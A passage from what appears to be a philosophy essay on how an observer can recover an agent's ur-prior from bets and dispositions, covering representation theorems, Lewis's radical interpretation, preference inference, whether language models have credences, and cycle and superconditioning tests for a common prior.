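so her credence in rain is 1/3. Nothing in the choice itself shows which is right.

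More bets won't settle the matter if money always has this extra value in the rain. Choices depend on probability multiplied by utility, so an observer can double the utility of everything in the rain, halve the odds of rain, and predict the same choices. Savage's theorem gives a unique answer only because it rules out utilities that depend on the circumstances in this way. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg, 2011) points out that the standard theorems therefore misdescribe agents whose utilities do depend on circumstances, as people's arguably do. The fine for inaccurate reports has the same problem. If money is worth twice as much to Ruth in the rain, she does best to report about 0.95 when her credence in rain is 0.9.

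The effect on a recovered prior is easy to work out. Take Ruth's credences before and after she looks out of the window, and suppose that an observer infers them from her bets without knowing about the taxi:

| Ruth's evidence | Her credence in rain | Credence inferred from her bets |
|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| It looks rainy | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| It looks dry | 0.10 | 0.18 |

In each row the inferred odds are twice the true odds, so the error in log-odds is always 0.69. The observer therefore correctly infers that a rainy view multiplies her odds by 9, but gets her prior odds wrong. If the taxi mattered more after a rainy view than before it, the observer would get the factor of 9 wrong too.

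Checking the inferred credences for consistency would not expose the mistake. From Ruth's bets before she looks, the observer would also infer a credence of 0.63 that it will look rainy, when her actual credence is 0.5. The average of the inferred later credences, weighted by 0.63 and 0.37, is 0.67, as conditionalization requires. The inferred ur-prior is therefore coherent, but it isn't Ruth's. To do better, the observer needs a prize whose value to her doesn't depend on the weather, or independent information about how much rain affects the prize's value to her.

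### Whether the numbers describe a state of mind

So far the observer has assumed that Ruth has credences and maximizes expected utility. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that without this assumption, the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Suppose Ruth's degrees of belief in heads and in tails are both 1/4, although they should add up to 1. If she takes the square root of each before using it to weigh prizes, she will choose exactly like someone with a credence of 1/2 in each. One could reply that this only changes the units, but Zynda's point is that the theorem doesn't show which description is true of her, so we need some further consideration, such as simplicity, to prefer the usual one.

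Meacham and Weisberg give an example in which an agent's preferences no longer follow from his beliefs and desires. Sherlock Holmes is a perfect maximizer of expected utility until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's credences and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain course of action would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, yet he prefers a course that keeps her safe. His preferences still satisfy the axioms, so the theorem still assigns him the credences he had before the blow. Meacham and Weisberg argue that ruling out such a state of mind as impossible takes an extra assumption, which a defender of the method has to justify.

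Meacham and Weisberg think nobody can justify the assumed link between preferences and credences. If the link is an empirical claim, psychology counts against it. People often act against what they know is best for them. David Christensen has argued that beliefs are also connected to much besides preference. Emotions such as fear can also interfere with how beliefs affect behaviour. Someone may know that cockroaches are harmless and still leave the room to avoid brushing one off a desk. Meacham and Weisberg argue that if the link isn't an empirical claim, what the theorem describes is of little interest as an account of belief. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that the theorems give no sign that the constructed probabilities match anyone's degrees of belief.

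In "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek describe a Zen monk who has opinions about the world but no preferences, so we can't infer his opinions from his choices. Eriksson and Hájek suggest that credence may be a basic concept, which we can understand without defining it in terms of anything else.

These criticisms are stronger objections to defining credences by preferences than to using preferences to measure them. Temperature is not the height of a column of mercury, and a thermometer can be wrong, but it is still useful when we understand what disturbs it. Similarly, Ruth's bets can be evidence of her credences if the observer has some independent idea of when her bets reflect her beliefs.

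### Lewis's constraints on interpretation

David Lewis thought that facts about what is reasonable help to settle what an agent believes. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974) he imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he would behave in any situation, and asked how these facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis held that the beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl must make sense of what he does and be roughly those he ought to have, given his history. For beliefs, he took this to mean that some single inductive method would produce roughly our beliefs from our evidence and roughly Karl's beliefs from his.

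Such a method plays the role of an ur-prior, and Lewis came close to saying so in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). He described an agent by a probability function C and a function U that gives the value of each possible world. C represents the agent's dispositions to form beliefs, which makes it an ur-prior on the dispositional account. The pair fits the agent if, whatever evidence she might receive, she would do something with the highest expected value, calculated from U and from C conditional on that evidence. Lewis therefore fitted C to behaviour directly, without measuring any credences first.

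He also saw that fitting Ruth's behaviour is not enough to determine what she believes and wants. Two possible worlds can be alike in everything she ever observes or does, even if the streets she never visits are ordinary in one and full of horrors in the other. An interpreter can swap the two worlds, giving each the probability and value that belonged to the other, without changing any prediction about her behaviour. With enough swaps, the interpreter can describe a sensible Ruth as someone who expects the unseen parts of the world to be nothing like the seen parts, or who longs for horrors she will never meet.

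Lewis's solution was to require that the beliefs and desires we attribute to an agent be reasonable as well as fit its behaviour. After seeing only green emeralds, an agent with a reasonable prior expects unobserved ones to be green rather than "green if examined before 2050 and otherwise blue", although every emerald examined so far fits that description too. Lewis explained the difference by saying that some properties, such as green, are more natural than others.

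This is a convincing reason to reject the bizarre versions of Ruth, but it helps less with the £1 bets. Ruth could reasonably have a credence of 1/2 in rain, or a credence of 1/3 and a need for taxis. We would need to know more about her life to decide between these using Lewis's constraint. The constraint is also a problem for anyone who wants to know how a particular agent weighs evidence, because the interpreter has to start with a view of how one ought to weigh it. If Ruth really does weigh evidence oddly, a charitable interpreter will tend to make her seem more normal than she is.

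### Irrational agents and simplicity

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an observer can't recover an agent's preferences just by choosing the simplest account that fits its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, irrationality and biases. Their result holds even if the observer already knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation.

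A "no free lunch" theorem shows that, without assumptions about the planner, any reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour. This is because, for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces that behaviour anyway. If Ruth takes an umbrella when it looks rainy, she may want to stay dry and be good at getting what she wants, she may want to get wet and always choose the action that best prevents it, or she may want nothing and be built to take umbrellas. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, because each account predicts the same behaviour in all of them.

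To see whether simplicity helps, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any complete account of Ruth is enough to generate her behaviour, so a short addition to the program can compute what she does and build one of the absurd accounts from it, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. The absurd accounts are therefore never much more complex than the simplest account that fits. Another short addition puts a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function, which reverses Ruth's preferences without changing her behaviour.

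The proof requires a programming language in which these additions are short. In a contrived language, the sensible account might be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible accounts are noticeably more complex than the absurd ones, mainly because a sensible account has to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people would have to include the strength of the effect for each product. Even if the conjecture is false, the problem with the minus sign remains.

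Armstrong and Mindermann don't model beliefs separately, so their theorems are not about credences, but the one-line proof extends to them easily. If the planner takes credences as well as rewards as input, a planner that ignores both is compatible with any credences. The minus sign also has a counterpart. Suppose Ruth's credence in rain is 0.1 whenever we would have said 0.9, and her planner swaps rain and dry weather before selecting an action. She takes her umbrella on the same days, and the description of her is only slightly longer.

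Unlike preferences, beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence, which gives an observer one way to rule out interpretations. The reversed Ruth becomes less confident of rain the wetter the street looks, which is a good reason to reject that interpretation of her. But this reason relies on our view of what a wet street is evidence for. An observer trying to recover her ur-prior is trying to find out what she treats as evidence for what, and so has to assume part of the answer.

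Savage's uniqueness result is consistent with this, because he in effect fixes the planner in advance by assuming that the agent maximizes expected utility. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative. They point out that people often agree about what someone else wants and where she is being irrational. They infer from this that people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. They hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, would be sufficient.

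### Inferring beliefs, preferences and biases together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, put such assumptions to work. They describe an agent by her prior beliefs about the world, her utilities, how randomly she chooses, and whether and how strongly she prefers immediate rewards. Some of their agents foresee that they will give in to temptation, and others don't. Each combination of these features gives a probability to any sequence of actions. An observer who starts with a probability for each combination can then apply the usual rule:

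P(agent's features | her actions) ∝ P(her actions | agent's features) × P(agent's features).

The last term is the observer's prior about what agents are like. It is separate from the agent's prior beliefs about the world, which are among the features the observer is trying to infer.

In one example, a woman takes the longer of two routes to a vegetarian café. The shorter route passes a doughnut shop, so she may be avoiding temptation. But the longer route passes a noodle shop that is closed, and perhaps she wanted noodles and thought it was open. If she was confident that the noodle shop was open, a strong liking for noodles best explains her route, but otherwise the route is no evidence of whether she likes noodles. The method returns all of these possible combinations of belief and preference instead of a single one.

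When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain such walks, most explanations matched features in their model, and people and model agreed on which three kinds of explanation were most plausible. In another test, an agent chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, because it allowed for temptation, whereas a simple count would favour the doughnut shop. Of the 50 people they asked, 54 per cent also said she preferred the café, which is barely a majority with a margin of error of 7 points. The test also measures agreement between the model and human judges, who may make the same mistakes as the model.

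*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to statements about belief. A hundred people watched a player search a maze for keys that opened the way to gems. If the player needed a blue key and walked straight past a box, both the people and the model concluded that the player did not believe there was a blue key in it. The model's ratings of such statements correlated with people's at 0.92 when it initially treated each statement as equally likely to be true or false, and at 0.86 when it initially treated every arrangement of the keys as equally likely. So the beliefs an observer infers depend partly on the observer's own prior, even when the player always knows where the keys are and the only possible goals are four gems.

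Joint inference is therefore a partial answer to Armstrong and Mindermann. It replaces the assumption that agents are rational with a list of ways they may be irrational, and we can then use data to choose among them. It can't identify a kind of irrationality that isn't on the list.

### Whether language models have credences

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) distinguishes two views of credence. Behaviourists treat credences as formal constructs that an observer derives from consistent preferences, as Savage did, while mentalists treat them as real psychological states that, together with desires, cause behaviour. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who describe a language model as confident usually mean it in the mentalist sense. These researchers cite the model's reports and the frequency of its answers rather than consistent choices,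 and they hope to learn about its internal processing or to make it honest about its uncertainty.

Keeling and Street consider it plausible that language models have credences in this sense, but they find the evidence inconclusive. Researchers have trained small separate networks to predict from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true, and these do better than chance. The activity therefore carries information about truth, but that doesn't make it a belief, let alone a belief held to some degree.

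Some theories of mind require less for an agent to have beliefs and desires. Like Lewis, many philosophers ascribe the two together, based on how well they make sense of what an agent does or would do. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) conclude that on such views language agents have both. These agents combine a language model with a memory, goals and a planning procedure. One of them, in a simulated town, had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and it invited residents and asked what they would like to do there. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify an agent's beliefs with sentences in its memory, and those sentences don't come with numerical credences.

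Even if the credences exist, Keeling and Street doubt that current methods measure them. A model usually samples its answer at random from a weighted set of possible tokens, so when it reports "75%" it might have reported something else. Researchers can repeat the question a hundred times and count the answers, but the count depends on settings that the user chooses, such as temperature, which controls how strongly the sampling favours likelier tokens. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, temperature divides the log-odds between them. A probability of 0.75 for "yes" at a temperature of 1 becomes 0.9 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.63 at a temperature of 2.

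Temperature is a worse problem for recovering a prior than Ruth's taxi. The taxi added a constant to her log-odds without changing the effect of evidence. Temperature rescales the log-odds, so evidence that multiplies the odds by 9 at a temperature of 1 appears to multiply them by 81 at 0.5 and by only 3 at 2. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual setting in training, and sampling from all the tokens. This removes the arbitrariness, but they still see no established reason to think that the frequencies reflect the model's credences.

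Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose to read credences from the token probabilities themselves. After the question "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of every way of assenting, such as "yes", "sure" and "indeed", and call the total as(p). Do the same for every way of dissenting, and call that total ds(p). The model's credence in p is then

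cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

If the assenting answers have a total probability of 0.6, the dissenting answers 0.2 and evasions the remaining 0.2, the credence is 0.75.

Keeling and Street consider nearly the same formula and reject it because it ignores answers such as "probably" and "perhaps", which also express attitudes to p. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.30, "no" 0.02 and "probably" 0.60. The formula gives a credence of 0.94, although the most likely answer is a hedge. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately exclude similar hedges, such as "I doubt that", because they want to ask whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credences. They couldn't do so if those expressions helped to determine the credences. This is a good reason to exclude hedges, but it doesn't show that the formula measures strength of belief.

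The proposal has an advantage over Savage's method because it doesn't guarantee coherence. The observer asks about p and not-p separately, and the two credences need not add up to 1, so experiments can test whether a model's credences cohere.

Hofweber and colleagues also doubt that every language model has beliefs to measure. They argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas the internal states of a model trained only to predict text are defective only if they predict the text badly. Truth could become a standard for those states if the model were rewarded for truthful answers in further training, connected to a camera, or trained on text selected for its truth. Even then, they don't think conditionalization applies to present models as a norm, because it is unclear what counts as a model's evidence. An observer who only wants to describe a model can place a passage of text before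 the question and stipulate that it is the model's evidence.

### Assertion and belief

Hofweber and colleagues' formula covers only what they call revealed belief, the belief that shows in a model's answers. If a model could lie, in the sense of asserting what it doesn't believe, its probability of answering "yes" would no longer indicate its credence. G. E. Moore noticed how closely assertion and belief are connected in ordinary speech. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, yet it is absurd to assert, because anyone who asserts that it is raining presents themselves as believing it. Reading the same words aloud from a worksheet isn't absurd, because the reader isn't asserting them.

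Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested twelve language models on sentences of this kind by asking whether a speaker called Robin made sense. On the whole, the models accepted Moore's sentences less often than coherent ones and more often than contradictions, as people do. When Robin was reading the statement aloud from a worksheet and adding her own comment, acceptance of Moore's sentences rose by an average of 53 percentage points for models that reasoned before answering and 40 points for those that didn't. Acceptance of ordinary coherent sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points respectively. So the models were sensitive to whether Robin was asserting the statement.

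The models did not seem to reach these judgements by working out what Robin believed. Zheng and colleagues asked each model what Robin might say in various states of mind and, separately, which states of mind might lie behind what she said. The two sets of answers often disagreed. Most models treated Robin as someone who asserts only what she believes. But they also allowed that Moore's sentence might come from a Robin who had good evidence of rain but believed it was dry, although by their own account she would have said that it wasn't raining. These mismatches were more frequent when the models reasoned before answering. Some models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning, which suggests that they were recalling the paradox and applying a rule about it. However, written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and Zheng and colleagues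 tested only one proprietary model, a small one.

These experiments concern the models' judgements about Robin, not the models' own beliefs. But they show that a model can handle talk about belief quite well without consistently connecting what a speaker says to what she believes. So if a model assigns a high probability to "yes" after "Do you believe that it is raining?", that is weak evidence that its answer to "Is it raining?" expresses a belief. A model that is playing a character or continuing someone else's text may be more like Robin when she reads from the worksheet. To infer a model's credences from its answers, an observer has to set up the questions so that the answers are, as far as anyone can tell, the model's own assertions.

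## Testing whether one prior fits all the credences

Suppose the observer now has a list of Ruth's credences and the evidence she had when she held each one. Ruth has an ur-prior only if a single probability function yields every credence on the list when conditionalized on the matching evidence. Her credences may be coherent on every occasion and still fail this test, because the test compares her credences across different bodies of evidence.

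### Odds and closed chains

Conditionalizing leaves the odds between the remaining possibilities unchanged. Write cr_E for Ruth's credences when her evidence is E. If E leaves open two possibilities, w and v, any ur-prior must satisfy

cr_E(w) / cr_E(v) = up(w) / up(v).

E does not appear on the right-hand side. So if two bodies of evidence both leave w and v open, Ruth's odds of w against v must be the same on both.

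An agent can break this condition without doing anything that looks foolish. Huttegger discusses an unmarked clock, which people can read only to within a minute. Suppose Ruth looks at such a clock after it has stopped. If the hand is at 10 minutes past, her evidence leaves open 9, 10 and 11, and if it is at 11, her evidence leaves open 10, 11 and 12. In either case she considers the middle position twice as likely as each of its neighbours. Her odds for 10 over 11 are then 2:1 in the first case and 1:2 in the second, and no ur-prior can give both. Most of us would blame the description of her evidence, not Ruth. If the hand looks closest to 10, that look is part of her evidence, and "somewhere from 9 to 11" leaves it out.

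Bodies of evidence that share only one possibility have no odds in common to compare, but they can still constrain each other through a chain. Suppose Ruth has mislaid her umbrella, which must be in the hall (w1), the car (w2) or the office (w3). The observer finds out what she would think if she learned that one of these places was empty:

| What Ruth learns | Her odds | Her credences |
|---|---|---|
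| Not in the office | Hall over car, 2:1 | Hall 2/3, car 1/3 |
| Not in the hall | Car over office, 2:1 | Car 2/3, office 1/3 |
| Not in the car | Hall over office, 4:1 | Hall 4/5, office 1/5 |

If the hall is twice as likely as the car, and the car is twice as likely as the office, the hall is four times as likely as the office. The weights are therefore 4, 2 and 1. Dividing by their sum gives the ur-prior (4/7, 2/7, 1/7).

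Ruth's brother gives the same odds as she does for the hall over the car and for the car over the office. But if he learned that the umbrella wasn't in the car, he would consider the hall and the office equally likely. Each of his responses is reasonable on its own, and he can't give conflicting odds for the same pair, because no two of his bodies of evidence share more than one possibility. Still, he has no ur-prior, because his first two odds together require 4:1 for the hall over the office, and he gives 1:1.

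To detect this, the observer can multiply the odds around a loop, from hall to car to office and back to hall. The product is 2 × 2 × 1/4 = 1 for Ruth and 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 for her brother. An ur-prior can fit all the credences only if the odds multiply to 1 around every closed chain of comparisons, or equivalently if the log-odds add up to 0. The condition on shared pairs is the shortest case, a chain that runs from w to v on one body of evidence and back on another.

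If there are finitely many possibilities, and the agent gives some credence to each one her evidence leaves open, passing the chain test is also enough for an ur-prior to exist. To construct one, the observer gives some possibility a weight of 1, then finds the weight of any other by following a chain of comparisons to it and multiplying by the odds at each step. Two routes to the same possibility form a closed chain, so they must produce the same weight. The observer then divides all the weights by their total. If no chain connects two possibilities, the observer can choose the odds between them freely, so the agent has more than one ur-prior.

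With three possibilities, the recipe needs only two comparisons to construct a prior, so only the third comparison can contradict it. An observer who had never asked about an empty car would have found an ur-prior for Ruth's brother identical to hers.

Credences of 0 need separate treatment because they make some odds zero or infinite. If an agent gives credence 0 to a possibility that her evidence leaves open, her ur-prior must also give it probability 0, and she must give it credence 0 on any other evidence. So no single ur-prior fits the scientist who once ignored theory V and later took it seriously.

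Economists have studied the same condition in games, where players often have different private information and it matters whether their differing beliefs could all have come from one shared prior. Rodrigues-Neto (2009), in *From posteriors to priors via cycles*, proves that they could if and only if every cycle of comparisons satisfies an equation of this kind. Checking every cycle would be tedious in a large problem, but Hellwig (2011), in an addendum with the same title, shows that checking cycles of length four or less is enough if every piece of information one player might have is compatible with every piece another might have.

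These results carry over to one agent if we replace the players with different ways she might inquire. Ruth can look out of the window and see a rainy or dry street, or she can read the barometer, which is low or high. Either view of the street can occur with either reading, so Hellwig's shortcut applies. Suppose Ruth would give odds of 3:1 that the barometer is low after seeing a rainy street, and 3:1 that it is high after seeing a dry one. For the odds to multiply to 1 around the four combinations, her odds of a rainy street given a low reading must be nine times her odds given a high reading. Odds of 3:1 and 1:3 would meet this condition. If she gave 2:1 and 1:2 instead, she would have no ur-prior, although most people would probably find those odds just as reasonable.

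### What conditionalizing guarantees

An agent who always conditionalizes is certain to pass. In his textbook *Fundamentals of Bayesian Epistemology* (2022), Michael Titelbaum calls this the Hypothetical Priors Theorem. Let cr_1, ..., cr_n be an agent's credences at successive times, all of them obeying the probability axioms, and let E_i be her total evidence at time i. If she reaches each set of credences from the one before by conditionalization, there is at least one regular probability function up such that, for every time i and every proposition A,

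cr_i(A) = up(A | E_i).

"Regular" means that the function gives every possibility a probability above 0. For this to work, the agent must be certain of nothing beyond what her evidence entails.

With finitely many possibilities, we can construct the prior by halving the agent's earliest credences and spreading the other half of the probability over the possibilities her evidence had already ruled out, in any way that leaves none at 0. If her evidence had ruled out none, her earliest credences can serve as the prior. Conditionalizing the prior on E_1 removes any added probability and restores her earliest credences. Her later credences follow because conditionalizing in steps is equivalent to conditionalizing once on all the evidence. *Further Constraints on Rational Belief* sets the proof of this equivalence as an exercise.

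The converse of the theorem is false, because an agent can have an ur-prior without always conditionalizing, as Ruth does when she forgets how a coin landed and returns to a credence of 0.5. But if an agent's evidence only ever grows and some ur-prior fits her credences, the same equivalence implies that she conditionalized at every step. So for an agent with a perfect memory, the functional account's test only checks whether she conditionalizes.

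This limits what an observer can learn from a record of actual beliefs. Someone who never forgets can't have all three bodies of evidence about the umbrella in turn. Once Ruth's brother has learned that it isn't in the office, he can't later know only that it isn't in the hall. His actual credences might therefore satisfy Titelbaum's theorem throughout his life, and the observer would have to compare his dispositions to find that his odds don't multiply to 1.

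### Why almost any shift can count as conditionalization

So far the observer has described the brother's evidence as "the umbrella isn't in the car". Suppose, however, that he learns this from their father, who knows where the umbrella is and always names one place where it isn't. The brother thinks their father dislikes mentioning the hall and likes mentioning the office. More exactly, he expects him to choose between the two empty places like this:

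| Where the umbrella is | Father names the hall | Father names the car | Father names the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | – | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| Car | 1/5 | – | 4/5 |
| Office | 1/5 | 4/5 | – |

If the brother has Ruth's prior of (4/7, 2/7, 1/7), he starts out thinking the hall is four times as likely as the office. But their father is four times as likely to say "not the car" if the umbrella is in the office as he is if it is in the hall, so the two factors cancel and the brother's odds of 1:1 after that remark are correct. His 2:1 odds after the other remarks are also correct. The brother therefore has an ur-prior if his evidence is what their father said, but not if it is only where the umbrella isn't.

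Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell showed in 1982 how far one can take this. Suppose an agent shifts from credences P to credences P′. An observer may add new propositions to the agent's original stock, provided that the enlarged function still agrees with P on the old ones. The observer then looks for some new proposition X on which the enlarged function yields P′. Philosophers call this superconditioning. As Huttegger presents the result, such an X exists if and only if there is some number B, at least 1, such that

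P′(w) ≤ B × P(w) for every possibility w.

With finitely many possibilities, the only shift this forbids is one that raises a credence from 0. Suppose Ruth goes to bed with a credence of 0.9 that it will rain tomorrow and wakes up with a credence of 0.2, having learned nothing. Her credence in no rain has risen from 0.1 to 0.8, a factor of 8, so B = 8 will do. The observer adds a proposition X with a probability of 1/8 and divides that eighth in the proportions of her new credences:

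| | Rain | No rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X true | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| X false | 0.875 | 0 | 0.875 |
| Total | 0.900 | 0.100 | 1 |

The totals in the bottom row are the credences Ruth went to bed with. Conditional on X, the probability of rain is 0.025/0.125, or 0.2. So she appears to have conditionalized on X overnight, although X is defined only as whatever would have justified the change.

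The trick also works for whole histories if the observer counts the date as part of Ruth's evidence, which seems reasonable because she usually knows it. For any five days in her diary, the observer can define a probability function that gives each day a probability of one fifth and distributes that fifth in proportion to her credences on that day. Conditional on any one of those days, the function gives her credences for that day. This works for any diary, including one in which she is certain on Monday that Lima is in Peru and certain on Tuesday that it isn't. Huttegger proves a similar result for two successive states of belief, and points out that the agent may be certain of a proposition in one and certain of its negation in the other.

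The observer can block this by requiring that the date make no difference to the question at hand, so that up(A | E and Monday) equals up(A | E and Tuesday). This requirement is obviously right for the location of Lima and obviously wrong for whether a shop is open. In less clear cases, the observer has to judge what Ruth should treat as irrelevant.

Superconditioning has more force if the observer considers all the credences Ruth might have ended up with, as well as those she did. Huttegger proves that one can represent a shift from a prior P to one of several possible later states P_1, ..., P_n as conditionalizing on one of n mutually exclusive propositions if and only if

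P(w) = b_1 × P_1(w) + ... + b_n × P_n(w) for every possibility w,

for some weights b_1, ..., b_n that are not negative and sum to 1. That is, the prior must be a weighted average of the possible later states.

If Ruth starts with a credence of 0.5 and would move to 0.9 after a rainy view or 0.4 after a dry one, she passes Huttegger's test, because the test ignores how likely she considered each view. To fail, she would need a more extreme pattern, such as moving from 0.5 to 0.9 after a rainy view and to 0.6 after a dry one, because no average of 0.9 and 0.6 is as low as 0.5, whatever propositions the observer adds.

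Huttegger extends the test to two sets of possible credences, which might belong to two people or to one person at two times. They can come from a common prior only if some average of the states in one set equals some average of the states in the other. Suppose that Ruth's credence in rain would be 0.6 or 0.9 after looking out of the window, and 0.2 or 0.5 after reading the barometer. Every average of the first pair is at least 0.6 and every average of the second is at most 0.5, so no prior fits. If a ticket that pays £1 for rain costs 55p, Ruth is certain to think it a bargain after looking out of the window and overpriced after reading the barometer. Adapting a theorem of Dov Samet, Huttegger shows that a common prior exists exactly when no bet is certain to look good under one set of credences and bad under the other.

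Adding propositions can be legitimate, because they may represent something the agent really has learned that the observer's list leaves out. In Richard Jeffrey's standard example, someone glances at a piece of furniture in a dim room and becomes somewhat more confident that it is green, but can't put into words what she saw. No proposition on the list captures her evidence, but it would be harsh to call her irrational. Brian Skyrms describes a machine whose probabilities shift in ways that its engineer can't explain in the terms available to her, although it may be conditionalizing all along on propositions in its own machine language.

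We can't distinguish these cases from Ruth's bad night by the mathematics alone. Huttegger concedes that the added propositions might be "mere mathematical artifacts", and gives an example in which the later credences are plainly defective. An agent will end up in one of two states of opinion, and in either one she will be 90 per cent confident that she is in the other. If her prior is a weighted average of the two, she passes the test. He concludes that having a superconditioning model is at most a necessary condition for rational learning.

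For the test to be informative, the observer therefore has to decide before looking at the credences what the evidence is, which of its features to treat as irrelevant, and which possibilities to distinguish. The observer can legitimately revise the description after a failure if the new description makes predictions of its own. If the brother's odds of 1:1 reflect what he thinks of their father's habits, then he should give 4:1 for the hall over the office when he looks in the car himself. If he still gives 1:1, their father's habits were not the explanation, and the observer has to look for another or admit that the brother's credences need repair.

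Adding their father's remarks also makes the prior harder to identify. The brother's responses fit (4/7, 2/7, 1/7), but they fit (7/18, 6/18, 5/18) equally well if he expects each of the three remarks with probability 1/3. Whatever probabilities he assigns to the remarks, some prior fits his responses. His responses fitted no prior when the evidence was described as an empty place, but they fit infinitely many when it is described as a remark, unless the observer also measures how likely he thought each remark was.

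### When many priors fit

Even when the observer adds no propositions, a lifelong certainty such as Ruth's about November leaves an agent with many ur-priors. To see how this affects what the certainty supports, suppose there is a fourth possibility, that someone has stolen the umbrella, but Ruth knows throughout that nobody has. Her three responses connect the hall, the car and the office. No comparison connects any of these with theft, so the observer can give theft any probability short of 1 and divide what remains in the ratio 4:2:1. Call the proposition that nobody stole the umbrella E. These are some of the functions that fit her credences perfectly:

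| up(E) | up(hall) | up(hall given E) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 7/8 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 1/2 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 1/100 | 0.006 | 0.57 |

The last column never changes, and only it affects what Ruth believes while she knows E. But whether E supports the hypothesis that the umbrella is in the hall depends on how the last two columns compare. E gives no support if up(E) is 1, but raises the hypothesis's probability a hundredfold if up(E) is 1/100. Meacham concludes that on the functional account there is no fact of the matter about whether such evidence confirms other hypotheses, because the functions that fit the credences give different answers.

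For some hypotheses, an agent's credences don't even settle whether her evidence counts for or against them. Suppose Ruth's credence that it rained yesterday is 0.5, and let up(E), the ur-prior probability that nobody stole the umbrella, be 7/8. Two ur-priors can fit everything she has ever believed and still disagree about whether E supports rain. One gives rain a probability of 0.9 in the event of theft, perhaps because thieves want umbrellas on wet days. Its overall probability of rain is then 0.55, so E counts slightly against rain. The other gives rain a probability of 0.1 in the event of theft, so its overall probability of rain is 0.45 and E counts slightly in favour.

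This answer is reasonable for someone who only wants to summarize Ruth's beliefs. If nothing in her life bears on what she would have thought without E, perhaps there is nothing further to know. But it is odd to say that E supports nothing in particular for her just because she has always known it, when it would have supported something definite if she had learned it later. The same problem arises for a language model if we count its training as evidence that it always has.

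The functional account can settle the matter if Ruth ever loses the evidence. In an example of Meacham's, an agent who has had E from the start gets amnesia, loses all her evidence and then has a credence of 0.5 in E. Her credences at that moment must equal her ur-prior, so up(E) = 0.5 and E can now support other hypotheses. Her amnesia may determine how much E supported them before she lost it, even though her earlier beliefs have not changed.

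On the dispositional account, the observer doesn't have to wait for amnesia, because what Ruth would think without E is already among her dispositions. Suppose that, if she didn't know whether someone had stolen the umbrella and learned only that it wasn't in the hall or the car, she would consider the office and theft equally likely. The four possibilities then have weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, so her ur-prior is (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8) and up(E) is 7/8. This one comparison leaves only one possible ur-prior. In general, if the observer's comparisons leave the possibilities in k unconnected groups, the observer needs k − 1 more comparisons, each connecting two groups that were still separate.

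Each additional comparison is a new test that Ruth may fail. If she would also consider the hall and theft equally likely after learning that the umbrella wasn't in the car or the office, her odds would imply that the hall and the office are equally likely, but she gives 4:1. No ur-prior would then fit all her answers, although infinitely many did before the observer asked the last two questions.

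It is possible that Ruth would be certain of E even without any evidence. Meacham thinks E should then support nothing for her, since she would treat it like a logical truth. Such certainty is coherent, and it corresponds to the top row of the table. We can't use a record of her actual credences to distinguish it from an ordinary certainty that she acquired early and never lost.

The observer can therefore narrow the set most by learning Ruth's credences when her evidence leaves open whether E is true. Asking her more questions while she knows E won't help. The observer could wait until she forgets E, or ask her about another umbrella that she thinks someone may have stolen. The second method assumes that she weighs evidence about both umbrellas in the same way. The observer could also ask her to suppose that she didn't know E, though her answer, like Donnie's about the lizard, might not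 match what she would really think.

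## Finding the closest rational fit

When his evidence leaves only two places where the umbrella could be, Ruth's brother gives odds of 2:1 for the hall over the car, 2:1 for the car over the office, and 1:1 for the hall over the office. The first two odds imply 4:1 for the hall over the office, so he has no ur-prior. On the loaded dispositional account, the observer should look for the closest rational fit, which is the permitted function that departs least from these responses.

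Meacham concedes that the account is incomplete without a measure of how closely one function fits another. The observer also has to decide which functions are permitted and how much each response matters.

### Fitting a family of responses

Meacham's rule refers to the best rational fits to f, a single function that represents the agent's evidential standards. This works for the gambler with a credence of 0.25 in heads, because one coherent function describes all his dispositions and violates only the Principal Principle.

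This method doesn't work for the brother, whose dispositions are a family of credence functions, one for each body of evidence, that no single function generates. Meacham says that every rational function fits an agent with no evidential standards equally well. If having standards means having a single function f, the brother has none, and any rational prior would fit him as well as any other. That can't be right, because his responses to evidence are so definite.

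The obvious remedy is to compare one response at a time. Let f_E be the credences the agent would adopt on evidence E, and let D measure the difference between two sets of credences. The misfit of a candidate ur-prior is then

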